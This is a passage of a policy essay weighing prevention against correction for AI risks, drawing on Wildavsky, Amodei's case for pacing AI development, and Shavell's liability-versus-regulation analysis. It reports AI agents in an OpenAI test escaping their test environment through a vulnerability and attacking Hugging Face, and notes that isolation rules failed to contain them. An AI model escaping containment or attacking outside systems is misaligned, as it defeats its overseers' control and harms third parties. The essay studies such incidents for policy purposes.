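Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thinks the company's post puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, because it subtly favours release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). For a failure with q = 0.1, there would usually be no such evidence before release, even if the expected loss avoided were several times the cost of prevention.

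The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, has a more basic objection. Its *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* argues that if a system has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to build it safely. If everyone died, nobody could learn from the mistake. OpenAI would have to reply that smaller failures will give enough warning first. However, the company itself calls lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones, so it can't rely on this argument completely.

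### Resilience and anticipation

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a more general case for learning from failure in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted *anticipation*, trying to predict and prevent dangers, with *resilience*, the capacity to cope with dangers once they appear and recover from them. He argued that people become safer largely through trial and error, so forbidding every trial that might go wrong also forgoes the safety that successful trials would have brought. A society that uses its resources on predicted dangers also has less left for unexpected ones. He still favoured anticipation for dangers that people understand well and can predict with confidence.

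The formula partly supports this view. Suppose a company faces 100 possible failures, each with the figures used above and a 60-day delay, for a total expected loss of $6 million. With $300,000, it can buy ten preventive measures, each against one failure, and save $480,000. If it spent the same money on monitoring that cut the delay to 20 days for every failure, it would save $4 million. But if it knew in advance which ten failures would arise, the ten measures would save $4.8 million. The value of prevention aimed at single failures therefore depends on how well the company can predict which ones will arise.

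Trial and error works best when trials are small and independent. If a new procedure fails at one hospital, others can learn from it. An update to a widely used chatbot is closer to one enormous trial, because any fault reaches every user at once. Developers can make AI more like Wildavsky's favourable case of small, independent trials by releasing updates in stages and keeping older versions ready, but this only helps with failures that show up at a small scale.

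### Slowing development so that prevention can keep up

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities to give risk prevention time to catch up. One reason is that AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, so capabilities may grow faster than people's ability to understand and control them. He also considers the attack on Hugging Face a warning. It did little damage, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved no better could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

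This is his worry, not a measured forecast, but the argument does not depend on the exact date. If the harm a failing system can do doubles every four months, a failure of the same length does eight times as much harm a year later. To keep that harm steady by correction alone, a company would have to cut its delay from 20 days to 2.5. If capabilities grow more slowly, the company has more time to shorten that delay and to find preventive measures that work.

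Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of capable agents. Researchers can learn much from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for better day-to-day operations, alignment, testing, and the study of what happens inside models. He agrees with OpenAI that developers learn from real systems, but he wants them to learn more from each one before building the next.

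Slowing AI development delays its benefits. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a year's delay could mean that a great many people die who would otherwise have been cured. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much it would lower the chance of catastrophe, which nobody has measured.

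A slowdown by one company also does little if its rivals carry on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposed legislation instead. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, except for safety work. Regulators could also block a model whose abilities had passed a threshold without matching improvements in safety, but he gives no figures for the thresholds.

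A wait of 60 to 90 days is roughly as long as developers took to discover the Medicare breach and the break-ins during misconfigured tests. The wait would help only if developers spent it searching for such incidents.

Anthropic has postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved staff to safety work. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed legislation but finds no explanation of why Amodei believes powerful AI can be built safely, or why Anthropic would notice in time if it could not. If thezvi's doubts are justified, a slowdown of months would allow time to prepare, but the problem may take much longer to solve.

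### Rules before harm or liability after it

Governments face the same choice between prevention and correction. They can set safety rules in advance, or let courts make companies pay for the harm they cause. The threat of damages also prevents harm, because it gives companies a reason to be careful. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four conditions that determine whether safety rules or liability works better.

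The first is who knows more about the risk. A developer usually knows its own system better than a regulator does, which favours liability. If a regulator required the $30,000 measure everywhere, companies that repair failures in 20 days would each waste $14,000.

Liability works less well when a company may escape a lawsuit. Victims of AI errors may not know that an AI system was involved, or may each lose too little to hire a lawyer. Suppose victims sue successfully over a quarter of the harms. At a 60-day delay, the measure prevents $48,000 of expected harm but saves the company only $12,000, so the company won't buy it.

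It also fails when a company can't pay for all the damage. A company worth $10 billion that risks causing $200 billion of harm can lose at most a twentieth of that amount. Insurance could pay for some of the rest, but probably not enough in a catastrophe.

Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts deal only with harms that have happened, while a regulator also has to inspect companies that would never have caused any.

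Whether liability or rules work better for AI depends on the kind of harm. Liability suits a faulty refund, where the customer knows who caused the loss and the company can easily pay. Rules suit rare disasters that would bankrupt the developer, although regulators also know least about those. Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) concludes that neither tool is necessarily better and that using both is generally best, because they have different weaknesses.

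Current proposals in the United States disagree on how much to rely on correction and how much on prevention. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* would leave compensation to existing common law and require developers to disclose how they test and shape their models, without regulating development itself. It would also bar several kinds of state AI law for three years while people learn more. The case for this approach is strongest where harms are visible and lawmakers can't yet tell which rules would help. Amodei wants rules as well as liability, and complying with the rules would not be enough to protect a company from liability. That is closer to Shavell's conclusion, and it deals better with harms too large for any company to pay for.

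### Where the positions part

There is little dispute about ordinary, repairable errors. Few people would delay a chatbot for a year because it sometimes converts units wrongly. Most would also agree that an agent should be prevented from deleting hospital records. The dispute is mostly about capable new models, where people disagree on the facts. Each side can find support in the Hugging Face attack.

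The damage was limited and both companies recovered, so the failure fits OpenAI's expectation that problems will appear while they are small enough to correct. Amodei concludes instead that the next such failure may be too large to undo. Who is right depends on how fast capabilities grow between warnings.

OpenAI had early alerts, but staff misjudged them and detection was slow. Resilience depends on reading such alerts correctly. Better procedures might fix that, which would strengthen the case for correction, but they would not help against a failure that is over within minutes.

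The attack was partly predictable. Developers knew that agents might try to escape a test environment, but not which vulnerability they would use. So a rule requiring isolation would have been reasonable, but it would still have failed.

OpenAI stood to gain from learning what its model could do, but much of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. A company that experiments on its own systems can reasonably choose to learn from mistakes. But when its mistakes harm others who never agreed to the experiment, it will tend to underestimate that harm unless the law makes it pay for the damage.
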